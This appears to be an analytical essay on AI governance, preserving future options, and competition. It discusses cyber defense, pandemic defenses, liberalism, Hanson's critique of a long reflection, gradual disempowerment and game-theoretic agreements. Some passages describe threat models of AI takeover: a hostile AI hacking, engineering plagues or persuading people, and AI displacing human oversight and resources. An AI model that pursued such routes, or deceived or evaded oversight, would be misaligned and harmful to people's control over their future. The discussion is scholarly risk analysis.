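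Two developments could help defenders. First, AI tools may tend to find the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe calculate that such overlap favors the defender. The security company VulnCheck identified 18 of Anthropic's findings that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them. The second development is formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to rule out whole classes of flaws. Galois' *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that AI could make such proofs cheap enough for wide use. This would come close to covering every point at once, although a proof covers only the properties that someone thought to specify.

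In direct contests between AI attackers and defenders, the results depend on what counts as success. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) reports on 23 contests in which AI agents defended systems against other AI agents. The defenders fixed 54.3% of the flaws, while the attackers broke in through 28.3%. But once the defenders also had to keep their systems running and prevent every intrusion, the difference was no longer statistically significant. In another experiment, a small model that companies can run on their own computers defended as well as a leading one, which is encouraging for supporters of dispersed power.

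Many organizations cannot take advantage of such tools. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes poorly funded organizations that have outdated systems and cannot adopt AI defenses, even though they face stronger attackers. Critical industries also need reliable products, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that defenders there lack standard ways to check the quality of AI tools, while attackers can use whatever works. Even good defenses are expensive. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) cites research on attackers who hide new flaws in proposed software fixes. The attack cost about a thousandth as much as the defense, and automated checks caught only about 62% of attempts.

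Anthropic's program also complicates the case for dispersed power. Defenders got a head start because one company controlled a powerful model and chose who could use it. In June it extended access to about 150 more organizations, subject to its requirements. If the company had published the model, every defender and every attacker would have had it before anyone had fixed the flaws.

### When one success is enough

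If a single successful attack could end civilization, defenses would have to be almost perfect. For there to be less than a 1% chance that any of Bostrom's 8,000 would-be destroyers succeeded, defenses could fail only about once in 800,000 attempts. No security system with millions of human users is likely to be that reliable.

A better defense limits how much harm a successful attack can do. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogens to future work, but Buterin illustrates the idea with a story about a pandemic in 2042. In his story, buildings filter their air, and pocket testers detect the new virus. About 60% of people put on a mask when the tester beeps and stay home if they are infected. Each infected person then infects fewer than one other person on average, and the outbreak dies out within two months.

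Suppose each person with a virus would normally infect five others, and clean air prevents 60% of those infections, leaving two. If 60% of infected people then pass the virus to nobody, and the rest still infect two each on average, the overall average falls to 0.8. An attacker who infected 100 people would cause about 500 infections in total. Ten such attackers would cause about 5,000, which is terrible but far from the end of civilization. The defenses would prevent a pandemic even if all ten attacks succeeded at first.

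Defensive technologies such as air filters can also help without being adopted everywhere. A country without clean air might suffer a devastating epidemic, but better-protected countries could contain the cases that reached them. Filters also work against airborne diseases that nobody has identified yet, whereas a vaccine usually has to match its target.

An attacker would look for a pathogen that could overcome these measures. Measles can infect about 15 people per case in a population without immunity. The same precautions would cut that average to 2.4, so the disease would keep spreading. A pathogen that spread by another route, or that the testers missed, could also spread despite the precautions. Biological defense can make the worst outcomes much harder to cause, but it may not be able to rule them out at a price people will pay.

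Superintelligence is a harder case for defensive technology. Buterin lists hacking, an engineered plague and persuasion as ways a hostile AI might take over the world. Each has a matching defense that would also be worth having against ordinary criminals. But a superintelligence might find a route not on the list, and people might not get a second chance to defend against it.

### Markets and elections instead of a guardian

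Goldstein and Salib's *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026) makes a broader case for dispersed power. They argue that liberalism, meaning market economies with democratic governments, is the best way to manage even a far future with advanced AI and settlements across space. In their view, nobody has to know in advance what the best future looks like, because liberal institutions discover and correct mistakes along the way.

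Goldstein and Salib's main analogy is to Karl Marx. He saw real dangers in industrialization, including downward pressure on wages and the accumulation of capital, and concluded that capitalism was heading for a crisis. He did not foresee how institutions would respond. Voters demanded a welfare state, workers moved into occupations nobody had imagined, and the American government broke up Standard Oil. They think that people who predict disaster from advanced AI often make the same mistake of projecting a trend forward without accounting for the reactions it would provoke.

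Markets can work without a central planner because prices reveal knowledge that people have but could not easily put into words, such as how much more they would give up for one product than for another. Elections let people replace a bad government without bloodshed. Voters only have to notice that things are going badly and vote for somebody else, even if they do not know which policy is best. The losers accept the result because they expect another chance.

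Goldstein and Salib think this becomes more valuable as the future becomes harder to predict and bad policies become easier to entrench. They are right about mistakes that leave voters alive and able to vote, but it does not help with a mistake that nobody can undo, such as releasing a pathogen that kills most people. Marx's forecast is also an imperfect comparison, since industrial societies had more than a century to adapt, and some still went through revolution and dictatorship during that time.

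Liberalism also needs enforcement. Standard Oil obeyed the law because courts and police could enforce it. In a democracy, citizens can replace the enforcer, so democracy is more relevant to the dilemma's fifth premise, that concentrated power is hard to reverse, than to its fourth. The world as a whole has no such enforcer, because no elected government has authority over the great powers.

AI might break some of the assumptions behind the argument:

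- **Each person has one vote.** If AI systems could vote, anyone with enough computing power could create millions of loyal voters and in effect buy an election. Goldstein and Salib suggest excluding AIs that simply serve a particular person, capping the AI share of the vote, or limiting how fast AIs can multiply. Each remedy needs someone to count and inspect AI systems.
- **Owners depend on the law.** If one private company owned all AI labor, Goldstein and Salib think that a majority could vote to tax, regulate or expropriate it. This assumes that the company's AI could not overpower the police and the army.
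- **Rulers fear revolt.** On one theory, elites first shared power because democracy was a credible promise to keep sharing wealth after the threat of revolution had passed. AI surveillance could remove that threat. Goldstein and Salib reply that new technology may also give ordinary citizens powerful weapons, and they cite Bostrom's vulnerable world.

The last reply is uncomfortable because if citizens can cause mass destruction to restrain their rulers, anyone who wants destruction for its own sake can cause it too. Buterin's approach would be safer here, because it would give citizens ways to protect themselves without giving them ways to kill millions.

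### Preparing to regulate

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock apply the idea of option value to governments. They think that AI could transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, perhaps within ten years, and that its benefits will probably outweigh its risks. Nobody yet knows how best to govern it. Strict rules now might be badly designed or drive developers abroad, but markets alone would neglect dangers to national security and democracy. Since governments need years to build expertise, waiting until the danger is obvious could leave them unable to respond.

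Winter and Bullock therefore want governments to prepare to regulate while imposing few restrictions for now. Developers would report on their most advanced systems, and employees could warn officials about dangers without fear of retaliation. Governments would test new models, share information with close allies, and write legal definitions that officials can update quickly. They would also publish voluntary standards for protecting model weights from theft. Winter and Bullock expect the cost to fall mostly on taxpayers and the burden on AI companies to be negligible.

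These measures would be useful under almost any of the other answers. A government that understands AI can more easily join a treaty, supervise a coalition's project or warn the public to strengthen its defenses. The measures are also easier to reverse than a global enforcer, since a legislature can repeal a reporting rule. But the ability to regulate helps only if governments recognize the danger in time and choose to act. An intelligence explosion that took weeks might move too fast for even a well-prepared agency. Expertise and flexible powers would also make it easier for a government to take over the leading AI project.

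### More actors, more chances

The strongest objection to all these proposals is that dispersing power also increases the number of actors who can take an irreversible step. If dispersal raised the number of actors in the earlier example from twenty to 2,000, each one's chance of wrongly taking the harmful step would have to fall from 5% to about 0.05% to keep the total risk at 64%. Defenses therefore have to improve about as fast as dangerous abilities spread to keep risk from rising, and faster to make anyone safer.

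Supporters can answer that dangerous abilities will spread anyway. If a laptop can soon do what a supercomputer does now, an enforcer will have to watch more people every year, and more closely. Good defenses would still work after the enforcer had lost track of who had these abilities. This is a strong reason to build defenses under any form of government, but a weaker reason to spread dangerous abilities sooner.

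Timing matters because dispersal can be irreversible. A company that publishes the weights of a powerful AI model cannot recall the copies, so publishing is a permanent choice made for everyone. If the company waits, it can still publish later, once people have repaired their software and cleaned their air. Arrow and Fisher's reasoning therefore favors spreading the defenses first, even though somebody must control the dangerous technology in the meantime.

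## The case against holding change back at all

The first four answers protect a civilization's options through enforcers, coalitions, treaties or better defenses. The fifth is that holding change back would do more harm than keeping those options open would do good. Robin Hanson, who also criticized Bostrom's case for stronger governance, has argued this most fully. He objects to preventing irreversible change in general, which he thinks a long reflection would require. He does not object to preventing nuclear war or pandemics, and he allows that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time before an especially important decision.

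### Small choices that nobody can take back

Hanson (2021) argued in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that irreversible change is ordinary. People make many small choices that tend to go in the same direction. Within a few decades, these can add up to changes so broad and deep that reversing them would be extremely hard, even if possible in principle.

Family size is a good example. Suppose couples in a country have 1.5 children on average, when 2.1 would keep the population steady. Each generation is then about 29% smaller than the one before, and after four generations only about a quarter as many children are born. The country shrinks without any couple deciding that it should, and its government couldn't quickly restore the missing generations.

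An enforcer has to stop a few unusual acts to prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, but it would have to control how people work, move and raise children to prevent ordinary change. Hanson concludes that preventing ordinary change would take global coordination "vastly stronger and more intrusive" than preventing catastrophes would, and that such coordination would deserve the name "world government". *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (Stocker, 2020) similarly argues that many people would have to give up short-term gains, and that only authoritarian institutions could make them do it.

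Medicine shows how hard it would be to decide what to forbid. Research on Alzheimer's disease might contribute to a cure for aging, and a society of people who never grow old might be impossible to undo. A guardian against irreversible change might have to allow the research but forbid anyone to live past 120 while the reflection lasted.

Hanson also doubts that the reflection would end. People would get used to a static world, and many would come to see it as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could veto the decision forever. If each generation had a 1% chance of making the regime permanent, the chance of it becoming permanent within 10,000 years, or about 400 generations, would be 98%.

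### What growth does to a long pause

Goldstein and Salib also argue from economic growth. They calculate that an economy growing 3% a year becomes roughly 360 times larger in 200 years (the exact figure is closer to 370), which changes society radically. If people wanted to spend 200 years preparing for such change, they would have to block even modest growth in the meantime, or the change would arrive before they had finished.

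Slower growth helps for a while, but not over the periods that supporters of a long reflection often have in mind.

| Yearly growth | Size of the economy after 200 years | After 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.2 times larger | About 22,000 times larger |
| 1% | 7 times larger | About 10^43 times larger |
| 3% | 369 times larger | About 10^128 times larger |

The last column also shows a limit of the argument. At 3% a year, the economy would grow by a factor of 10^80, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, in about 6,200 years. Growth will almost certainly slow long before then, whether or not anyone tries to stop it. The argument is therefore strongest against a period of reflection that starts soon and lasts a few centuries, and weaker against one that starts after most of the growth has happened.

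Goldstein and Salib also consider two kinds of reflection that would not block growth. Liberal societies have debated what is valuable for centuries, so perhaps they are already in a long reflection, but then it is unclear what its supporters want to add. Alternatively, a superintelligence could do the equivalent of millions of years of human thinking in an hour. But if most people rejected its conclusions, imposing them would be illiberal.

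MacAskill had already rejected that kind of obedience in an interview quoted in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020). He said it would be reckless to tell AI systems to figure out what is right and then do it. He would rather have them supply arguments and let people judge, perhaps handing over more of the judgment very gradually. This keeps people in charge, but it limits reflection to the speed at which they can follow the arguments, so growth could still outpace reflection.

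### Whether a pause would make people think worse

A related argument is that a long reflection would be a great stagnation, and that people would get worse at the thinking the pause was meant to allow. In war, trade and engineering, false beliefs have consequences. A company that misunderstands its customers loses money, and a bridge built on bad calculations falls down. Without such tests, ideas might spread because they are enjoyable to believe or because believers punish anyone who disagrees. Also, in an economy that does not grow, one person's gain is another's loss, so people would have more reason to use moral arguments to claim a larger share, and would choose the conclusion before the argument.

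Critics point to Japan, which severely restricted foreign contact for more than two centuries and, they say, produced no great intellectual advance. But Japan had widespread schooling and its own mathematical tradition during this period, and its rulers were not trying to make moral progress. Competition is also a better test of factual beliefs than of moral ones. Aristotle defended slavery even though he lived among city-states that constantly traded and fought.

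MacAskill's book on the long-term future proposes a different test, in which people show which societies they prefer by moving freely between them. It also suggests that international rules might limit each country's population so that none could dominate the rest. These proposals conflict, because the most attractive countries would reach the limit and have to close their borders. Somebody would also have to enforce the limit, perhaps by controlling births as well as migration. The stagnation argument is speculative about how people would think, but it adds to what a guardian might have to control.

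### A world government without rivals

Hanson also objects that a government enforcing the pause might decay, destroy itself or work so well that it removed the pressures that keep a society healthy.

In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson observes that some systems renew themselves while others become rigid. Programmers keep adding features to software until its parts depend on one another so heavily that it is easier to start again. Legal codes grow more complex in a similar way, though rulers occasionally simplify them, as the Roman emperor Justinian did. Older companies grow more slowly. Industries with many competing companies keep innovating, but innovation falls sharply when very few companies dominate. Hanson asks whether global governance is more like a competitive industry or a single aging company, and whether keeping it simple would be enough to prevent decay.

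He leaves this as a question, and his evidence is mixed. For example, he notes that a company's chance of dying does not seem to rise with age. The argument is also much stronger against a government that manages the economy than against one that only forbids a few weapons. Still, a new company can take an aging one's customers, while a decaying world government would have no rival to replace it.

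However, decay might end the government's power. In an earlier post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson expected a world government to promise too much and to inspire less loyalty than nations that feel threatened from outside, so the first attempt might fail and leave many people vowing never to try again. Such a collapse could be terrible, but it would mean that the government's rule was not permanent. Hanson advised supporters of world government to first improve how large organizations work.

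*World Government Risks Collective Suicide* is about the danger that a world government would destroy itself. Hanson uses "suicide" to cover both deliberate self-destruction and any broken thinking that leads to it. A person whose mood changes every month needs about a thousand months in a row without a suicidal one to live 83 years. A world government would have to avoid such moods for much longer. To have an even chance of lasting 10,000 years, it would have to keep the risk of a suicidal mood below about 1 in 170,000 each month. If one power destroyed itself in a sufficiently decentralized world, others would take its place, but under a world government there would be no others left to do so.

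Readers of Overcoming Bias replied that governments do not have moods in this sense, because with elections and divided powers a dangerous idea has to stay popular for years before it becomes policy. One reader assumed that a world government has the same yearly risk of suicide as an individual, 13.42 per 100,000. It would then have a 98.7% chance of surviving a century but only a 26% chance of surviving 10,000 years. The rate is arbitrary, but slow-moving institutions would still leave some risk.

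Other readers pointed out that nuclear-armed rivals already create this danger. If two rivals each had that yearly rate, and either could destroy everyone, the chance of surviving 10,000 years would fall from 26% to 7%. Hanson's argument therefore favors many powers only if no single power can destroy the others along with itself. Supporters of defensive technology hope to create that condition, but it does not hold for pathogens or nuclear arsenals today.

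Hanson's most unusual worry is that a world government might be very competent. In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, he judges governance by whether people like it, whether it solves the problems they give it, and whether the society under it remains adaptive (able to survive and reproduce over the long run). Past governments were too weak to manage most of life, so cultures had to compete, and those with harmful habits tended to lose. A more capable government could protect such habits from competition.

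He has in mind futarchy, a system he invented in which people vote on measurable goals and betting markets choose the policies most likely to achieve them. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he imagines a world futarchy whose goals are to preserve itself and please its residents. It might give people what they wanted and prevent rivals from arising, while the population shrank comfortably toward extinction.

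This objection is to badly chosen goals, not to competence. Hanson thinks the same system could reverse a civilization's decline if its goal were incompatible with collapse. But someone would have to choose that goal, and choosing such goals well is much of what a long reflection is for. In *A Governance Innovation Crisis*, he adds that cultures can stay adaptive through unplanned evolution or deliberate management. He thinks the world now has too little variety and selection for unplanned evolution to work, and no proven form of government for deliberate management. So even on his view, leaving things alone does not solve the problem.

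### Which replies answer the coercion objection

Supporters of a long reflection can say that only a few kinds of steps need blocking. Ord, whom Hanson quotes on Overcoming Bias, guesses that the world could best achieve existential security with the "bare minimum" of binding international rules. In the interviews MichaelA collected, MacAskill describes a reflection that begins with far more advanced technology than today's. During it, people would mainly hold off on settling the stars or building civilization in one particular way.

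This reply answers the coercion objection when the forbidden steps are rare and easy to see. A government could stop expeditions to other stars without telling anyone how many children to have. The reply is much less convincing for another of Ord's examples, allowing people to adopt a great variety of new biological forms, because many clinics might be able to offer the treatments. Accepting it also means giving up part of the original aim, since languages, family life and attitudes would keep changing during the reflection, and some of those changes would be practically irreversible. Supporters could answer that such changes are reversible in principle, but Hanson replies that if we ignore how hard a change is to reverse, perhaps nothing except extinction is irreversible.

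Another reply is that growth need not remove options. MacAskill's essay on viatopia for Forethought lists material abundance and technological capability among the things a society should have, alongside a wide range of possible futures. A richer society can do more, and an economy could become 370 times larger without anyone claiming another star system. This answers much of Goldstein and Salib's argument, because a society could forbid a short list of steps without blocking growth itself. But growth would also let more people afford the forbidden steps, so enforcement would probably have to expand with the economy.

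A society that already has the means to change quickly would have to stop people from using them in order to stay static. Early societies changed slowly because they lacked those means, not because a government held them back. Some defenders infer that people are well suited to a static society because technology hardly changed for most of human history, but this does little to answer the coercion objection.

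The remaining reply is that Hanson cares less whether the future matches present values. His book *The Age of Em* describes a world in which software copies of human brains do nearly all the work. Many readers find it horrifying, but he says it contains a great deal that he values, probably more than today's world does. He would prefer an unrestricted version of it to an endless reflection. This disagreement affects how much anyone should sacrifice to keep options open, but it does not make the necessary control any less intrusive. Someone who shares none of Hanson's values could still accept his account of what the control would involve.

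### Options that close without a decision

Hanson's own account of history shows the harm that unrestrained change can do. In a passage quoted by a reader of Overcoming Bias, he describes how hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures gave way to a few hundred national ones, and then to a single dominant culture among the world's elites. Many ways of life disappeared, and no assembly representing all those people ever considered whether they should. In October 2026 Hanson warned that civilizations might keep rising and falling indefinitely unless people find ways to adapt other than "mass death and fragmentation". People living under a failing culture can suffer terribly before a better one replaces it, even if competition corrects mistakes in the long run.

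Goldstein and Salib accept a different drawback. They would favor liberal institutions even if those achieved only 10% of the value physically possible, as long as no other institutions would achieve more. This is reasonable if the alternative is a world government that would probably turn bad. But anyone who takes this position must accept that some futures, perhaps including ones most people would have preferred, will become unreachable without anyone having decided to give them up.

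## Does competition close options that nobody chose to close?

The dilemma starts with one actor taking a ruinous step, but competition might also close options through many ordinary decisions that each make sense to the people making them. If so, dispersing power will not keep options open. Bostrom counts this among the problems that only a singleton might solve, while Goldstein and Salib think markets and elections can handle it.

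### A future that nobody chose

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Such a future need not be bad. The definition excludes compromises in which nobody gets exactly what they want, and competition that people set up on purpose, such as elections.

Assadi's historical example is the rise of farming. Farmers got more food from a piece of land than hunter-gatherers did, so their populations grew larger and they tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to move away, take up farming or die. After thousands of years almost everyone farmed, even though early farmers were worse fed and sicker than hunter-gatherers. The writer Jared Diamond called farming the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi replies that it was not really a mistake,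 because nobody chose it.

The example shows that competition can determine how nearly everyone lives, but not that it leaves fewer options. Farming ended foraging for most people, but it also made cities, writing and industry possible. Competition closes options for good only if later generations cannot change course. Assadi describes two ways this could happen. If technology stops advancing, the practices that win at that point could keep winning indefinitely. Or competition could change what people want, so that by the time anyone can choose a future, they already have the values that competition favored.

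### Three conditions and a lower bound

Assadi names three conditions that could each in principle prevent an evolutionary future. They correspond closely to a global enforcer, mutual restraint and defensive technology.

| Condition | How it could help | Precedent | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| World government | It bans practices that bring an advantage but that people do not want | None: no state has ever ruled the whole world | It might become a tyranny or fall apart |
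| Strong multilateral coordination | Competitors agree to hold back together | Fishers in Alanya, Turkey, who shared out fishing spots by lot and enforced the rules themselves | States struggle to make binding promises |
| Strong defensive advantage | A group can ignore its competitors and survive | Hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands, before farmers had ships that could reach them | Future technology may favor attack |

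A world government would also have to last. If it broke up after a million years, it would have covered only about a thousandth of the billion years or so that the Earth may remain habitable.

If an evolutionary future is certain whenever all three conditions are missing, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

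If each of these is one half, the result is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%. To get below 1%, someone would have to give each condition about a 79% chance of holding if the earlier ones did not, or be almost certain that one of them holds. Assadi does not defend any particular number, but argues that ruling out an evolutionary future takes a lot of confidence.

The calculation assumes that nothing else could prevent an evolutionary future. If worlds without any of the three conditions still avoided such a future half the time, they would contribute only 6.25% to its probability. The calculation also leaves out human extinction and AI takeover. If there were a 20% chance of one of these happening first, the original 12.5% would fall to 10%.

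### How competition selects technologies and values

In a 2015 paper on technological determinism (the view that technology largely drives social change), the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed that military and economic competition can restrict the paths that societies take. A society may refuse a technology, but if the technology makes its users much stronger, that society loses ground to those that adopt it.

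The historian Alex Roland, whom Jedlička (2026) cites in *Why do we need social singularity?*, prefers to say that technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it. Both views can be right. Each society makes its own decision, but the societies that still exist centuries later may be the ones that adopted the technology.

Digital minds could speed up this selection, because they could copy themselves easily and their owners could modify them to work harder. Bostrom has raised the extreme possibility, which Assadi repeats, that such minds might lose conscious experience altogether if it did not help them compete. The economy might then be enormously productive with nobody in it to enjoy what it produced.

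Robin Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) applies similar reasoning to space. Colonists who use resources for anything except founding more colonies may gradually lose out to colonists who do nothing else. Suppose two groups start out equal, but one spends a little on art and comfort, which leaves it 1% smaller after each round of settlement than it would otherwise be. After 500 rounds, it has less than 1% of the total. If unclaimed territory had run out after 70 rounds, and each group could defend what it had, that group would still have about a third. The amount that competition eliminates therefore depends heavily on how long the competition lasts.

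### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a process that could begin much sooner and requires neither a war nor a rebellion by AI. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well largely because they depend on people. For example, about 60% of US GDP goes to labor, and consumer spending makes up about 70%.

Suppose AI becomes better and cheaper than people at most work. Companies that insist on human oversight fall behind companies that let AI decide. As wages shrink, people have less to spend and gain less by going on strike. Governments begin to rely on taxes from AI profits and can automate their police and armies, so they need less from their citizens. An automated army would also have no soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd.

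Culture could change for a related reason. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* notes that cultures have so far had to keep people economically productive, and therefore alive. If AI did the work, a culture that harmed people could spread without that limit.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments may not correct the economy, and voters may not correct their governments, because a problem in one area can spread to the others. For example, companies that profit from automation can spend those profits on lobbying and advertising for more automation. People might grow richer for a long time while losing influence. In the worst case, AI businesses would outbid people for land and energy, and people could no longer afford necessities.

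*Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that workers will compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. If the teams are more efficient but their work reflects human values less well, those values could lose influence while many people still have jobs. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a similar drift toward a "Hollow Economy", with high measured output and little human control. In its model, people can prevent this, for instance by sharing ways to check AI's work and making someone legally liable for its mistakes.

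### Costly practices that survive

Many practices survive even though they seem to put their followers at a disadvantage. Assadi mentions countries that restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and fossil fuel pollution makes workers ill. Religions and constitutions have also lasted for centuries without obviously being the most competitive ones.

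He doubts that this freedom will last, for two reasons. First, most people now live far above subsistence, so they can tolerate some inefficiency. That surplus could disappear if economic growth eventually stops while populations keep growing. Second, technology now changes so quickly that competition has little time to weed out practices that do badly at any one stage, but it would have more time if change slowed.

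If the second reason holds, rapid AI progress might for a while protect practices that are a disadvantage in competition. But if digital minds can copy and modify themselves within days, competition among them might keep up even with very fast technological change.

### Copying whatever works

Another reply is that actors with good values can copy their rivals' methods. The AI researcher Paul Christiano developed this idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), which takes its name from an argument in game theory. In tic-tac-toe, the second player cannot have a guaranteed way to win. If one existed, the first player could make any opening move and then use the same method, since an extra mark on the board is never a disadvantage.

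Suppose one group wants to fill the galaxy with happy people and another wants to fill it with paperclips. Both first need energy, knowledge and security, so the first group can do whatever the second does and use its share differently at the end. If it starts with 99% of the resources and competes equally well, it can expect to finish with about 99%. Competition would then leave values roughly as influential as they were at the start, so an evolutionary future would not be certain even without Assadi's three conditions.

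This requires people to be able to build AI that reliably pursues their values. Even then, it can fail in several ways:

- **Forbidden methods.** A group that refuses to lie or exploit others cannot copy a rival that succeeds by doing so.
- **Vulnerable bodies.** People need food, air and protection, which cost resources and give enemies something to threaten.
- **Time to think.** A group that stops to consider what it values may lose territory to one that does not.
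- **Changing values.** A group that wants its descendants to share its values has to spend effort on this, while a less concerned rival can save the expense.
- **Love of growth.** A group that values expansion for its own sake will burn a whole galaxy's resources to reach the next one slightly sooner.

The third problem is especially awkward for a long reflection, and the last is hard to solve by agreement. The paperclip makers have a reason to sign a treaty that slows a wasteful race, because they lose resources in it too. A group that loves growth does not regard the waste as a loss, so it lacks that reason to sign. Others would have to prevent such a group from arising or defend themselves against it, which again requires an enforcer or a defensive advantage.

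Competition might also preserve more of what people value than these examples suggest. *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (2025) traces human values to the same struggle for survival that produced complex life. If that is right, further competition might again favor values people would recognize, such as friendship. A commenter on *when does competition lead to recognisable values* objects that a sufficiently capable AI could, without feeling any friendship, work out when cooperation would benefit it. This objection is serious because such an AI might not need the feelings that make people loyal.

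### Whether voters could stop gradual disempowerment

If their labor lost its value, many people might have no resources to compete with, and copying a successful strategy would help them little. Goldstein and Salib think voters would respond by taxing AI and redistributing the money. Most people would be affected, so a majority would support redistribution. People would then remain the main customers, and companies would still have to make what people wanted.

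Part of the disagreement is about "rentier states", whose governments live mainly on income such as oil revenue. Kulveit and colleagues use them to show that a government that does not need its citizens' taxes can ignore their wishes. Goldstein and Salib answer that the theory applies only to income from outside the domestic economy, which few citizens help to earn. They argue that if citizens owned the AI, they could refuse to pay taxes or threaten to stop production. Goldstein and Salib also point to Norway, whose government has great oil wealth but still responds to voters.

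Norway was already a stable democracy when it discovered its oil, so it shows that a democracy can survive oil wealth. But Norway still needs people to serve as soldiers and officials, so it is weak evidence about a country where AI does those jobs too.

Goldstein and Salib also question whether human labor would become worthless. Suppose an AI system earns $1,000 an hour doing research and could do an hour of a person's bookkeeping in six minutes. Using it for the bookkeeping would cost $100 in lost research, so a company could pay a person up to $100 for that hour. This argument holds as long as AI systems are scarce and have plenty of valuable work to do. But if people and AI need the same scarce energy or land, wages could fall below what people need to live on.

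The argument from voting is stronger within a democracy than between countries, because elections in one country cannot remove competitive pressure from another. Goldstein and Salib accept that expropriating or heavily regulating an AI company would slow growth. Suppose two countries start out equal. One shares its wealth and grows by 20% a year, while the other neglects its people and grows by 30%. The second economy is 2.2 times as large as the first after ten years and five times as large after twenty. If the second country became a military threat, the first would have a reason to spend less on its citizens. Real differences in growth might be much smaller, and a strong defense could protect the first country anyway.

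Another objection, from Jedlička, is that accounts of gradual disempowerment include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process. People act on what they expect. Depositors who expect a bank to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money, and workers who expect AI to replace them may organize against it long before it does. He thinks the mere approach of superintelligence might cause an upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity".

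This makes a smooth, unopposed decline less likely, but opposition might still fail, turn violent or succeed in only a few countries.

### Quick destruction and slow erosion

Some competition destroys options quickly. An arms race might end in nuclear war, or a company might release an unsafe superintelligence because a competitor was close behind. In these cases there is a particular act to forbid. Rivals could watch one another for signs of it, or an enforcer with limited powers could prevent it.

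Gradual disempowerment involves no such act. A company that replaces fifty accountants with AI could hire them back. As with the small choices Hanson describes, the danger comes from the combined effect of many such decisions.

Slow erosion therefore adds less to the case for a guardian than it seems to. In the earlier comparison, it raises the risk without a guardian (u), but if the guardian forbids only a few ruinous steps, it raises the risk under one (r) by nearly as much. Lowering r again would require the intrusive control over ordinary life that Hanson warned about.

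Slow erosion also leaves more time to learn and respond, which favors delaying any permanent solution. But delay is safe only while people keep the means to change course, such as elections that matter and an army that needs human soldiers, and gradual disempowerment would weaken those means.

Assadi points out that anyone who believes competition matters much more than leaders' decisions should also doubt that their own decisions can stop the erosion. He thinks promoting coordination between states may be more promising than promoting a world government.

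### Evidence that could settle the disagreement

People can fail to get the future they wanted for reasons other than competition. *The choice transition* observes that the world today does not seem close to what people in the 1870s probably hoped for their great-great-grandchildren. But people then could not have foreseen nuclear weapons or social media, so ignorance may explain much of the difference.

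Better evidence would come from comparing actors who have similar technology but make different choices.

| What to compare | Result if competition decides | Result if people can still choose |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that do and do not require human approval of AI decisions | Companies that require it lose customers and investors | They keep their market share, or the law makes their rivals follow the same rule |
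| Countries that do and do not share AI profits widely | Countries that share fall behind and then share less | They keep pace, and others copy them |
| Democracies before and after wages become a small part of income | Governments pay less attention to voters | Governments pay about as much attention as before |
| AI agents that may and may not deceive others in simulated markets | Honest agents end up with fewer resources | Honest agents do about as well |

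Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of GDP, its share of major company decisions, and how much money it spends without supervision. These figures would show whether people were doing less, but not whether they were losing control. Goldstein and Salib could accept that AI will do most of the work and still expect voters to stay in charge. To tell the two views apart, researchers would also need to track people's after-tax incomes and how closely government policy follows public opinion.

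The comparison of democracies before and after wages shrink would be the most informative, but it is not yet possible because governments still depend heavily on human workers. The simulated markets could provide evidence sooner. If honest agents consistently lost, that would count against strategy-stealing, though rules that punish deception might change the result. Researchers could run the same markets with and without such rules to see how much enforcement honest agents need to survive.

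## When can an agreement between rivals enforce itself?

Rivals who would all be better off holding back can sometimes do so without an enforcer. In a self-enforcing agreement, each party keeps its word because breaking it would leave that party worse off. If the United States and China could reach such an agreement about AI, they could restrain each other without concentrating power in an enforcer. Game theory gives fairly exact conditions for when an agreement is self-enforcing.

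### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two rivals each choose whether to hold back or to cheat by racing ahead. The table gives the payoff to each.

| | B holds back | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| A cheats | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better by cheating whatever B does. If B holds back, A gets 5 by cheating instead of 3, and if B cheats, A gets 1 instead of 0. B is in the same position, so both cheat and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back.

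Repetition can change the result. Suppose each rival holds back until the other cheats, and then never cooperates again. Let δ be the weight a rival puts on the next period, so that a point next period is worth δ points now. The weight is lower if the rival is impatient or doubts that there will be a next period. Holding back for ever is worth

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + ... = 3 / (1 - δ).

Cheating brings 5 now and 1 in every later period, which is worth

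5 + δ / (1 - δ).

Holding back is at least as good if 3 / (1 - δ) ≥ 5 + δ / (1 - δ). Multiplying both sides by (1 - δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 - 4δ, or

δ ≥ (5 - 3) / (5 - 1) = 0.5.

A rival that values the next period at least half as much as this one will therefore keep the agreement. The general result is called the folk theorem. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) points out that it requires patient players, endless repetition and actions that everyone can see. If both rivals knew which period was the last, they would cheat in it because neither could be punished afterwards. They would then have no reason to keep the agreement in the period before, and so on back to the start.

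### Hidden cheating and a decisive prize

Now suppose that cheating stays hidden for k periods. The cheat gets 5 in each of them and 1 afterward, so holding back is worthwhile only if

3 ≥ 5(1 - δ^k) + δ^k, or δ^k ≥ 0.5.

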